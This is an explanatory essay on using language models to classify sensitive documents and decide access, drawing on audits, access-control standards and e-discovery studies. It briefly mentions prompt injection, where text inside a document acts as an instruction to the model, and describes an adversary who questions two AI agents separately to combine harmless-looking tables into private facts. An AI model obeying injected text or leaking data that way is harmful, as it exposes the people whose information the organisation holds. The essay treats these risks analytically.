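# Can language models replace human security staff in classifying data and gating access?

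## What security staff decide and what a model would take over

Information classification means sorting documents and data by how much harm their release could do. Access control means limiting each of them to the people and programs with a right to it. Hospitals, banks, law firms and armies do both. Security and compliance staff share the work with ordinary employees, who mark the documents they write. Large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text, which can follow instructions in ordinary language) can now attempt either job. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the US Department of Defense would start a small trial of automated classification within six months.

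### One document's path

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment set in a fictional small clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, including doctors, nurses, patients, billing specialists and IT contractors. The experiment separates several steps that are easily confused in a real office.

First, somebody gives the note a sensitivity label, a mark that shows how sensitive a document is. A company might use "internal" and "confidential", and an army might use "SECRET". The invented clinic has seven labels, and the note gets the one for mental health, substance use, HIV and reproductive care. Next, somebody writes the access-control list, which names the roles or people with permission to see the document. For the clinic's most delicate notes, the only entry is "Doctor". When someone asks to see the note, a person or a system must make an access decision,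 a ruling on whether the requester may see it. The job title alone is not enough, because the doctor must also have an authorised relationship with the patient and be asking as a doctor. She is refused if she asks in an administrative capacity. Finally, software carries out the decision by opening the file or keeping it shut.

Enforcement needs no judgement, and in this clinic the ruling doesn't either, because a policy gate makes it. A policy gate is ordinary software that applies a written access rule and always gives the same answer to the same request. The gate that Thornton and colleagues built compares the requester's role, capacity and patients with the note's access-control list, label and subject. It never reads the note or the wording of the request. But many written rules settle fewer requests than this one does. For example, when an employee asks for the salary file "for the reorganisation",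 a manager has to decide whether that is a good enough reason.

Labelling a document takes judgement, but most of the evidence is in the document itself. A psychiatrist's note about psychosis, for example, is a mental-health note. Thornton and colleagues call the label descriptive and the access-control list, which sets out who may read the document, normative. The note's contents don't determine whether the clinic's nurses ought to read it. The law may narrow the choice, but HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, does not specify which nurse in a clinic may open a particular patient's record. Somebody with authority over the clinic has to choose, and a model that writes the list without knowing that choice is guessing.

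People also use judgement when they turn a rule in ordinary language into one that software can apply. The *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), the standard American handbook from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such rules can be ambiguous and hard to encode. It gives the example of a hospital rule that only authorised medical personnel may open a patient's record. Before software can apply that rule, someone must decide whether a pharmacist or a medical student counts.

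### Original and derivative classification

Governments split labelling into two jobs with very different powers. Original classification is the first official decision that a piece of information is secret. Derivative classification means marking new documents to match that decision. In a rough office equivalent, the directors decide that the price in a planned merger is confidential, and any analyst who then puts the price in a slide deck has to mark the deck confidential too.

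According to the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), only a senior official with written authority may make the original decision to classify information. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak would do to national security. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official also decides how long the information stays classified, up to 25 years, and records the decision in a security classification guide, which lists the classified elements of a programme and their levels. The manual forbids officials to classify something merely to hide a mistake or spare an agency embarrassment.

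Derivative classifiers have no such discretion. They are a large group, because the Department of the Air Force (2025) includes everyone who processes classified correspondence or uses classified systems. They must work from the guide or from the markings on their source documents, and may not rely on memory alone or on general impressions of what tends to be secret. Some of this work is clerical matching, but a paraphrase can change the classification level of the information or remove the need for any marking, so the classifier has to understand what a new sentence reveals.

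A model could plausibly do the matching, but original classification requires a prediction of harm and a named official who will answer for it, in court if necessary.

### Who may see it

Authentication is the check that a person is who she claims to be, and authorization is the decision to let her see or do something. A nurse's badge and password show that a request comes from her, but not that she may open the chart. Hu and colleagues describe a woman who works as a gate guard for one company during the week and as a shift manager for another at weekends. She is the same person on Saturday, but she has no authority to guard her weekend employer's gate. The models considered here would take over authorization and leave passwords and badges as they are.

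The simplest way to record an authorization is an access-control list of names. Each folder needs its own list, which stays the same until somebody changes it. If someone on the payroll folder's list moves to marketing, she keeps her access unless the folder's owner remembers to remove her. Over the years, people accumulate privileges this way.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs instead. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) gives the example of a manager who may approve documents and view sensitive data, and a staff member who may only submit reports. A new manager gets all of a manager's permissions at once. The scheme becomes harder to manage when access depends on more than the job. If a hospital wants to grant access only to people with recent privacy training, and only at certain sites, it has to create a role for every combination of job, training and site, a problem administrators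 call "role explosion".

Attribute-based access control deals with this by checking characteristics of the person, the document and the circumstances against a rule. Hu and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse practitioner can read those records as soon as someone enters her job and department, without any change to the rule or the files. Rules can also cover time and place, for example by letting a doctor open records only during working hours and inside the hospital. NIST describes an orthopaedist who arrives from a neighbouring state after a mass-casualty event. The hospital's system checks her credentials and specialism and gives her access only to the patient records, radiology and pharmacy ordering. Somebody has to keep the attributes correct, because a nurse who left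 cardiology last month can still open the records if the system lists her as working there.

The principle of least privilege is that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies it to software processes as well as users, which matters when the process is a language model with access to files. In the clinic, an IT contractor who repairs the server needs to restart it but not to read charts, so giving him the charts would be over-permissioning. The military version is called need-to-know. Under the rules that the Department of the Air Force reproduces, a person must have a current security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a valid need for the information in an authorised task. Staff can check the first two against records, but deciding whether the need is valid takes judgement about the person's work, which written rules capture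 less well than the rest of an access decision.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any of these decisions can result in wrongful disclosure, which is releasing or permitting what the rule says to withhold, or wrongful refusal, which is withholding or denying what the rule says to release. These errors often begin when the data is classified. If someone labels the psychiatrist's note as an ordinary internal memo, the gate will correctly apply the rule for memos and let the receptionist read it.

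Wrongful disclosure and wrongful refusal harm different people. When the clinic wrongly discloses the note, the patient bears most of the harm, and the clinic cannot make anyone forget the diagnosis. When it wrongly refuses, the harm falls on the doctor who asked and whoever she was trying to treat. She can usually ask again an hour later, but not in an emergency, so it would be a mistake to treat refusal as the safe error. Both errors can also do harm with military secrets. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that under-classified information can expose a capability or plan to an adversary, while over-classified information may never reach allies who need it to coordinate.

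At least on paper, security staff can be held accountable both for disclosing classified information and for classifying information they should not. The Department of the Air Force manual provides for sanctions against people who negligently do either.

The usual rule in access control is to refuse when in doubt. *Access Controls*, an overview from the American research organisation RAND, lists denial by default among the recommended safeguards, and the clinic's gate works that way. Original classification has the opposite rule. The Department of Defense manual directs officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. A model that does both jobs therefore can't just be told to be cautious, because leaning towards secrecy whenever it was unsure would violate the Pentagon's rule.

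### What a language model adds to older tools

Software already helps label data. The oldest method searches for keywords and patterns. Microsoft's version uses regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters such as the sixteen digits of a payment card, and treats nearby keywords as evidence that the digits are a card number. The method takes little computing power and anyone can see why it flagged something, but it finds only what someone has described in advance.

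A trained classifier learns from examples. According to Microsoft's *Trainable Classifiers*, the customer supplies documents that belong to a category and others that do not, often hundreds in all, and then corrects the software's first predictions. The classifier can then recognise a contract or a merger plan by its general character, even if the document contains no telltale number. To improve a published classifier, the customer has to delete it and start over with larger sets of examples.

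An email might read, "She's on the new tablets and the voices have stopped, so the board needn't know." A pattern search would find no number or diagnosis in it. A classifier trained on clinical charts may well miss it, because an email between colleagues looks nothing like a chart. A language model can recognise a remark about somebody's psychiatric treatment, and if its instructions include the clinic's labelling rule, it can propose the right label and give a reason. Its main advantage over both is that it can apply a rule written in ordinary language to a text that nobody foresaw. Microsoft now sells an agent on that basis, which searches an organisation's files and messages from plain-language requests, without keywords or trained classifiers.

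A model can be set up for the job by prompting or fine-tuning. A prompted model receives the rule and the document together each time, so an administrator can change its behaviour by rewriting the rule. A fine-tuned model has had further training on an organisation's own examples. Zisad fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, for a system in which students submit, review and grade homework. The rules included "no grade until there are two reviews". A program generated 10,000 sample requests, each with the correct answer and a written reason, and the model learned to return both. Since the program worked out every correct answer from the written policy, a policy gate could have given the same answers without a model. A model is more useful where the rule is vague or the facts have to be extracted from prose.

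Flexibility has drawbacks in both set-ups. A language model may answer the same request differently on different occasions, which a policy gate never does. The model also reads its instructions and the document through the same channel, which allows prompt injection, where text placed in the material it reads acts as an instruction.

### What "replace" can mean

Replacing a member of staff with a model could mean any of three arrangements, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

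1. **The model advises a person.** It proposes a label or a ruling, and a human accepts or rejects it. Microsoft's *Sensitivity labels are automatically applied or recommended for your files and emails* describes the everyday form, although the tool behind it need not be a language model: a bar appears above the document with a suggested label, and the writer clicks to apply it or closes the bar.
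2. **The model decides clear cases and refers the rest.** Referral means sending a case the model is unsure of to a person. A clinic might let a model grant routine requests from treating doctors and pass anything odd to the privacy officer. Somebody has to set the threshold for "unsure", and the scheme works only if the cases the model would get wrong are mostly the ones it refers.
3. **The model decides alone.** Its answer takes effect with no human in between, as in Zisad's design, where the model's "allow" or "deny" is the ruling. People may still audit the results afterwards.

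The line between advising and deciding is less firm in practice. If an employee clicks "apply" on every suggestion, the model is in effect making the decisions, even if it is officially only an adviser. An automatic system can also work within limits. When Microsoft's software applies labels without asking, it never replaces a label that a person chose by hand or swaps a label for a less sensitive one, so these changes can only make a file more restricted.

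The arrangement can also differ from one step of the document's path to the next. Thornton and colleagues examine a compromise in which a model labels every document once, in advance, and a policy gate then grants or denies all requests. The model never sees a request, but it alone determines who may read what, because its labels include the access-control lists. The gate will apply the model's mistakes to every later request.

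## What can be reasoned out before any test

Some conclusions about using language models to classify data and gate access follow from arithmetic or from the nature of the task, and hold for any model. But each depends on premises, and some of those premises are doubtful.

### Accuracy when secrets are rare

Suppose an agency has to decide which of 10,000 documents to release, and 200 of them (2%) are sensitive. A model catches 90% of the sensitive documents and wrongly withholds 1% of the rest, so it leaks 20 and needlessly holds back 98. With 118 mistakes in 10,000, it is 98.8% accurate, but a clerk who released everything unread would still be 98% accurate while leaking all 200 sensitive documents.

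| | Sensitive documents leaked | Harmless documents withheld | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |
| The model | 20 | 98 | 98.8% |
| A more cautious model | 0 | 294 | 97.1% |

The cautious model in the last row catches every sensitive document, but it has the worst accuracy of the three models because it withholds 3% of the harmless ones. Accuracy counts a leak and a needless refusal as one mistake each, and this archive holds 49 harmless documents for every sensitive one, so the figure mostly reflects how a model handles harmless documents.

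Weighting the scores doesn't fully solve this, because under any weighted average, one system can beat another overall while doing worse on the score that matters most. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof of this and recommends setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error, which a system must stay within before its average is considered.

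For access decisions, the imbalance is often reversed, with more forbidden requests than permitted ones. In the clinic that Thornton and colleagues invented, the rules forbid 2,261 of the 2,520 possible requests. A gate that refused every request would be 89.7% accurate, but it would also prevent doctors from opening any charts.

Security researchers know this problem from intrusion detection, where software watches a network for rare attacks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that such software needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher finds that the field still has no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be. If only 20 of the agency's 10,000 documents were sensitive, the same model would withhold about 118, only 18 of them sensitive. Staff who checked the withheld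 documents would read more than five harmless ones for every sensitive one.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends two other measures for rare events. Recall is the share of sensitive documents that the model catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of withheld documents that are sensitive, which is 180 out of 278, or 65%, in the original archive. The paper also warns that these figures mislead when rare cases are more common in the test than in real life. If half the documents in a test set were sensitive, the same model would reach a precision of 99%, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure to an agency that would get 65% in practice.

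### When automatic release pays

An organisation also has to decide when preventing a leak is worth the staff time. Let *p* be the chance that a document is sensitive, *L* the cost of a leak, and *R* the cost of a human review that would catch it. Automatic release costs *p* × *L* on average, while review costs *R* every time, so automatic release is cheaper only when *p* is below *R*/*L*. If a leak costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the model should release a document without review only when the chance that it is sensitive is less than one in a thousand.

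The idea goes back to a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold *p* falls on, not its exact value. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also shows that multiplying all the costs by the same number changes no decision, so the agency doesn't need to put a monetary value on a leak. It only has to say how many reviews it would pay for to prevent one.

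In the archive of 10,000, the model clears 9,722 documents, of which 20 are sensitive, or about one in 486. If preventing one leak is worth 1,000 reviews, preventing all 20 is worth 20,000, and having people read every cleared document takes only 9,722. Under the rule, the agency should therefore check everything the model cleared, so a model with 98.8% accuracy would save it from reading only the 278 documents withheld. A model that could also rank the cleared documents by risk would be much more useful, because the agency could release the safest ones and have people review the others.

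The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every leak. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) drops that assumption and adds the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of the review. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time on sensitive and harmless documents alike, the threshold would move from one in 1,000 to one in 800 if only missed leaks mattered. But this reviewer also withholds a fifth of the harmless documents, and if each wrongful refusal costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold rises to about one in 270. The agency should therefore release more documents without review when its reviewers are less accurate. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which applies a similar rule to legal cases, also warns that referral to a person is not guaranteed to improve the decision.

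Reviewers' time is also limited. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* proves that an organisation with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the cases where review is expected to prevent the most harm, and that each extra review then prevents no more expected harm than the one before. Doubling the review team will usually prevent less than twice as much harm.

The premise that anybody knows *p* is shakier. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that may decline to answer, cautions that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates, as a language model's always are. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) had four small language models sort support tickets into eight queues and state their confidence, with and without worked examples. They were overconfident in all eight set-ups. With examples,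 GPT-4o-mini reported complete confidence on every ticket and was right on 46% of them. After Gupta corrected its scores using a separate set of tickets, the score was 48% for every ticket. This was close to the model's overall accuracy, but a uniform score gave no help in choosing which tickets to send to a person.

Gupta assumed that a misrouted ticket costs five times as much as human triage, so the rule allowed automatic routing only at 80% confidence or more. With corrected confidence scores, seven of the eight set-ups referred every ticket to a human, and the eighth routed 19 out of 1,000 automatically. These models were small and received no definitions of the categories, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. The same rule cut wrong routes from 15.3% to 3.5% when applied to a much simpler statistical classifier trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. But Gupta's threshold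 allows one error in five, while the threshold for the leak allows one in a thousand, and an organisation would need thousands of test cases to confirm a rate that low.

Even a well-calibrated score becomes inaccurate when the share of sensitive documents changes. Elkan gives a formula for correcting it, which assumes nothing else about the documents has changed. Suppose a classifier was built on a collection in which half the documents are sensitive, and it correctly rates a certain kind of memo there as 90% likely to be sensitive. In an archive where 2% of documents are sensitive, the correct figure for the same kind of memo is about 16%. Conversely, a classifier built on an archive with few sensitive documents will understate the risk in an office with many, which is the more dangerous error.

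### Permission is not in the text

The discussion so far has been about whether a document is sensitive. Deciding who may see it is a separate question, and there is an argument that better models will not help answer it.

Suppose two clinics hold the same psychiatric note, but one clinic's medical director lets ward nurses read such notes and the other's restricts them to doctors. A model that sees only the note has the same input at both clinics, so any access-control list it writes will be wrong for at least one of them. A more capable model would understand the note better, but it still couldn't learn the director's decision from it.

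American secrecy law has the same structure. Under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), need-to-know is a determination, made within the executive branch, that a person requires specific information for authorised government work. A model cannot detect a need-to-know before an official has made that determination. Permission can also change while the document and the reader stay the same, because an agency head may authorise disclosure to an otherwise ineligible person in an emergency that threatens life.

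The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a general theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on this kind of observation. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) holds that the gathering and sharing of information must suit the context and obey that context's norms of distribution. The theory is a standard for judging flows of information rather than documents. A patient's diagnosis may properly go to a doctor for treatment, but sending the same words to an employer may be a violation. Even *the danger of contextual integrity*, an article that argues against the theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

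Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, set out what the theory requires. A description of a flow needs five parameters:

- the sender
- the person the information is about
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for a medical check-up

An analysis of whether to share a document is inconclusive unless we know whom the document is about, what type of information it holds, who is asking for it, and on what terms they would receive it. The document usually shows the first two but seldom the last two.

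Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also complain that researchers who test language models tend to equate complying with a statute with respecting privacy. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. The theory includes a further stage for judging whether an established norm is itself legitimate, based on who gains, who loses and which social values suffer. An access-control system has no such stage, since it applies whatever norm the authority has chosen.

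The argument is weaker where nearly all organisations follow the same custom, because the text is then a good clue to the rule. A model could predict from its training data that the receptionist may not read psychiatric notes. Such predictions will fail where organisations differ, and the document doesn't show which cases those are. Thornton and colleagues' experiment fits this, since their models matched the clinic's sensitivity labels much more often than its access-control lists.

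One objection is that the model can be given the missing policy and context along with the text. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach permission labels to the user, the documents and the tools. They train a model to write down which permissions the request requires, then which ones the user holds, and then its decision, before it answers. Three small open models trained this way refused nearly all unauthorised requests.

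But once someone has supplied all that, the remaining step is often trivial. In Li and colleagues' formal version, a request is authorised when the user's labels include every label the task requires. A policy gate can compare two lists without error, so there is little reason to accept a model that gets "nearly all" decisions right. Li and colleagues have one good answer, which is that a model may reveal secrets it absorbed during training, and a gate in front of the filing system can't prevent that. An organisation can avoid this problem by keeping restricted material out of the training data.

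That leaves the model to apply the rules that call for judgement, for example by deciding whether "for the reorganisation" is a good enough reason to open the salary file. Somebody with authority still has to say what counts as a good reason, preferably with examples, or the model will again have to guess.

### Mistakes that repeat

A language model and a group of staff with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose an agency holds 100 similar memos about one secret programme, and any reviewer, human or model, has a 5% chance of misreading such a memo as harmless. If 100 members of staff each judge one memo and err independently, about five memos will leak. If a single model judges all of them and treats them alike, there is a 95% chance that none will leak and a 5% chance that all 100 will. The expected number of leaks is five in both cases, but the staff would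 almost never leak all 100. Josh Wallin, the Washington think-tank fellow, raised a related worry about the Pentagon pilot when he told Lawrence that AI might misclassify information at a faster scale.

This argument requires models to be consistent and people not to be, and neither is entirely true. Models vary from one run to the next on borderline cases. A majority vote over several runs should remove that kind of error, but not any consistent bias. When Thornton and colleagues combined five runs of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 by vote, the combined labels permitted more forbidden requests than any single run did. Staff who share a handbook, a training course and a fear of blame may well make the same mistakes.

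Some evidence suggests that people still differ more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of any two models, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The human figure comes from older research on other questions, and forecasting isn't classification, so the comparison supports the premise but doesn't prove it.

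Adding a second model as a check helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of that agreement may only reflect wrong answers that would tempt anyone. But the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is more worrying for a security office, because the two best models on the market may miss many of the same things.

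However, a repeated error is easier to correct than an isolated one. If a model misreads every memo that uses a programme's nickname, an auditor who finds one such memo has a clue to the others. Someone can then add the nickname to the instructions and rerun the model over the whole archive. Finding a tired clerk's slip helps the auditor correct only that document. Repair is simpler still in Thornton and colleagues' design, because a person can trace every wrongful disclosure to a particular entry in a document's label and edit that entry.

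That advantage is considerable if the audit comes before the memos are released, and much smaller afterwards. It also requires an auditor who doesn't miss the same things as the model, which is a reason to prefer a person or a very different kind of software. An outsider who discovers what the model misses can exploit it repeatedly.

### Harmless documents that add up to a secret

Suppose the clinic's appointment book shows that a certain man is booked into room 4 at three o'clock on Tuesday, and the staff rota shows that room 4 is the HIV clinic on Tuesday afternoons. Neither document contains a diagnosis, and a careful reviewer might release either one. But anyone who has both knows or can guess why the man was there.

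This is the aggregation problem, and it undermines an assumption behind everything above, that judging each document correctly is enough. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone and that would itself merit classification. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, makes a similar point about raw data such as bare GPS coordinates, which seem to have no meaning and so escape the norms that protect more obviously personal information.

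*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) reproduces the problem using AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. One agent holds a table matching ID numbers to names, and another holds a table matching the same numbers to products. Each truthfully answers questions that look harmless given only its own table. An adversary who questions both can work out which person goes with which product, which neither table shows.

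Information can also pass through several people before it does harm. In an example from *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a person confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. *Beyond Disclosure* calls the result a compositional privacy harm when each step is lawful in itself, every step is necessary for the harm, and the whole chain takes the information out of its original setting and hurts somebody. A reviewer who examined only one of the steps would be right to find nothing wrong with it.

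People are as vulnerable to aggregation as models are, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer human staff. Speed makes the problem worse, however. Lawrence notes that the effect may accelerate if the Pentagon automates declassification, since adversaries would have more fragments to piece together. A policy gate protects against aggregation only if it keeps a history of requests. Thornton and colleagues' gate ignores all previous requests, so it would release the appointment book and the rota, one after the other, to anyone with permission to see each.

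Checking every combination of documents for what they reveal together soon becomes impractical. An archive of 10,000 documents contains nearly 50 million pairs, and some secrets take three or more documents to reveal. A language model could search for suspicious combinations far faster than any human team, which may give it a real advantage here. But it would need to read the whole archive, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege and would make the model a valuable target. It would also have only the agency's own documents to search, and a staff rota that is safe to release now could become dangerous once another office publishes an appointment book.

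## How reliable people are, alone and when checking a machine

A model that misses one sensitive document in ten may be a good or bad replacement for a security officer, depending on how many the officer misses. The officer's miss rate is hard to find. Most of the evidence on classification comes from audits, in which inspectors check documents that staff have already marked. Lawyers have come closer to a proper experiment by giving the same documents to separate teams.

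### Audits of classified documents

The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the US National Archives, inspects how federal agencies handle classified information. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that inspectors visited five agencies, read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. Inspectors aim to read about 1% of the documents that an agency reports as derivatively classified, plus three to five originally classified ones. Reaching even that target was difficult. One agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most turned out to be email replies and forwards. Four of the five agencies mainly use information that other agencies classified, so the 34% is not an estimate for the whole government. The sample is also tiny compared with the 49 million derivative decisions that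 agencies reported in 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. Nobody has published a government-wide count since.

The most common mistake was a missing list of sources on a document that cited "multiple sources". Others included the wrong name on the "classified by" line or the wrong duration. These mistakes make a classification harder to challenge later, but they don't put information at the wrong level.

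The inspector general, the internal watchdog of the Department of Defense (DoD), reviewed 220 documents for its *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013). It found some discrepancy in 70% of them, but only 23, about 10%, were misclassified or over-classified. The Federation of American Scientists questioned even the 10% figure in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, objecting that the inspector general had mainly examined how officials classify information, not what they classify and why.

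Published error rates also depend on how the auditors count, so a model can be made to look good or bad by choosing which human error rate to compare it with. The oversight office's *1991 annual report* gives a rate of 8%, which is 164 discrepancies divided by the number of documents. Courthouse News reported that the Justice Department's inspector general found 357 marking errors in 141 documents, which is 253% by the same method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* reports that the oversight office examined more than 1,000 documents in 2008 and questioned whether the classification was appropriate in over 25% of them.

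The most informative audit of the substance of classification decisions is the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO)'s *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). Agencies had removed at least 25,315 records from the open shelves of the National Archives because they might contain secrets. The auditors drew a statistical sample of 1,353 and judged that 64% clearly met the standard for classification, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. In the attached *ISOO Director's Message* (2006), J. William Leonard wrote that even trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time".

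Leonard's claim is stronger than the sample can support. The sample contained only records that somebody had chosen to withdraw, so 64% is a precision, the share of withheld documents that deserved withholding. It doesn't measure how often reviewers were right to leave a record on the shelf, and the Department of Energy alone had re-reviewed more than 35 million pages. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also deliberately removed some unclassified records to disguise which ones it wanted to protect, so not every wrong withdrawal was a mistake of judgement. The share that clearly met the standard ranged from 50% to 98% across the re-reviews, so there is no single human rate for a model to match.

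In one case from the audit, involving 55 boxes of State Department intelligence records, a reviewer and the archives miscommunicated. As a result, staff released some records that the State Department and the CIA meant to withhold, and withheld some that they meant to release. This kind of error can happen even when reviewers judge every page correctly.

Many inconsistencies begin with the instructions. The oversight office's inspectors found faults in eight of the nine classification guides they examined for the 2024 report. Two guides did not give a level for every element of information, and at one agency none of the employees interviewed used the guide or knew it existed. Pentagon auditors had earlier warned that poor guides can lead different programmes to classify similar information differently (Nextgov, *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds*, 2022). More than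 60% of the derivative classifiers questioned for the 2013 evaluation had seen this happen. Most chose the higher level, although under the executive order, officials in significant doubt should choose the lower one. A model working from a faulty guide would have the same problem. It might apply the guide more consistently than staff do, but it could not supply a level that the guide's writer left out.

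Error rates also depend on who does the checking. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) concerns information that is sensitive but not secret. Documents containing it must carry a block of text on the first page that names the responsible office and the type of information. When the department's components reviewed about 48,000 of their own documents from 2023, they reported that 9% lacked this block. For the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), outside auditors checked 300 documents and found that 48% lacked it. The auditors did not draw a statistical sample, and their results ranged from 2 documents out of 43 at one organisation to 44 out of 44 at another, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an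 organisation should expect its departments to understate their error rates when they check their own work.

Lawrence reported that the Air Force notice preceding the Pentagon's pilot attributed high error rates and frequent over-classification to outdated manual tools. The audits support this complaint, but they are weak support for using language models. Most of the errors they count are missing headers, blocks and source lists, which ordinary software can fill in or require the writer to supply. A language model is relevant to the smaller number of errors where someone misjudged the content.

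### Lawyers reading the same documents

In American lawsuits and some government investigations, each party must hand over the documents relevant to a written request. Lawyers call such documents "responsive" and the process "discovery". A reviewer reads each document and decides whether it fits the request, much as a classifier decides whether a document falls under a classification guide.

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, studied Verizon's review of 1.6 million items for the Justice Department when Verizon bought its competitor MCI. The review took 225 lawyers about four months, working seven days a week, and cost $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers read the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. The teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents.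 One team agreed with the original lawyers on 76%, and the other on 72%.

Those agreement rates make the reviewers look more consistent than they were, because most of the documents were irrelevant. The original lawyers had marked only 488 of the 5,000 as responsive. A program that marked nothing as responsive would have agreed with them 90% of the time, more often than either team did.

Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

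kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The teams would have agreed on 61% of the documents by chance, given how often each said "responsive". Their kappa was therefore (0.70 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used a simpler measure called overlap, the number of documents both teams marked responsive divided by the number at least one team marked. Both teams marked 580 of the 2,067 documents that at least one marked, an overlap of 28%. Each team's overlap with the original lawyers was only about 16%.

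Other studies also found a lot of disagreement. In an experiment by Ellen Voorhees that Grossman and Cormack describe, professional information analysts judged 13,435 documents against 49 search topics, and the overlap between pairs of analysts was 42% to 49%. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers on one set of documents and found low agreement, with no group clearly better than the rest.

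Some of this disagreement comes from fatigue and wandering attention, and some comes from reviewers using different thresholds for relevance. Verizon's original lawyers marked about 10% of the sample as responsive, while the later teams marked 24% and 29%. Reviewers who are equally good at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones will still disagree if one of them is more inclusive. A second reading can correct a slip, but somebody with authority has to decide how inclusive to be. Software has an advantage here because a manager can set its threshold once for the whole collection, while 225 lawyers each apply their own.

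The disagreement also makes it hard to say how accurate anyone is. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer who co-wrote the study, ruled on the 1,487 documents that divided the two teams. He sided with Team A on 796 and Team B on 691. Grossman and Cormack then scored the teams against the resulting answers and compared these scores with the teams' scores against the original review. They also calculated F1, an average of recall and precision that stays close to the lower of the two.

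| Team and standard of correctness | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, against Oot's rulings | 77% | 61% | 68% |
| Team A, against the original review | 49% | 20% | 28% |
| Team B, against Oot's rulings | 84% | 56% | 67% |
| Team B, against the original review | 54% | 18% | 27% |

Each team's F1 falls by more than half, although its work is the same in both rows. Neither standard is fully reliable. Oot ruled only on disagreements, so whenever both teams made the same mistake, it counted as correct. The original review contains whatever errors 225 overworked lawyers made. Even a perfect language model would get a poor score on documents like these if the people who wrote the answer key were unreliable.

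Roitblat and colleagues also tested two commercial classification systems, which predate language models. The systems agreed with the original review on 83% and 84% of documents. They found about the same share of the responsive documents as the human teams did, with fewer false alarms. Grossman and Cormack considered the comparison inconclusive because the machines' lead was small compared with the effect of changing the standard. They also analyzed a 2009 trial by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a government-sponsored series of search experiments. They found that two teams using software, which read only a small part of the collection, got better results than the official assessors would have got by reading all of it. The assessors were law students and professional reviewers.

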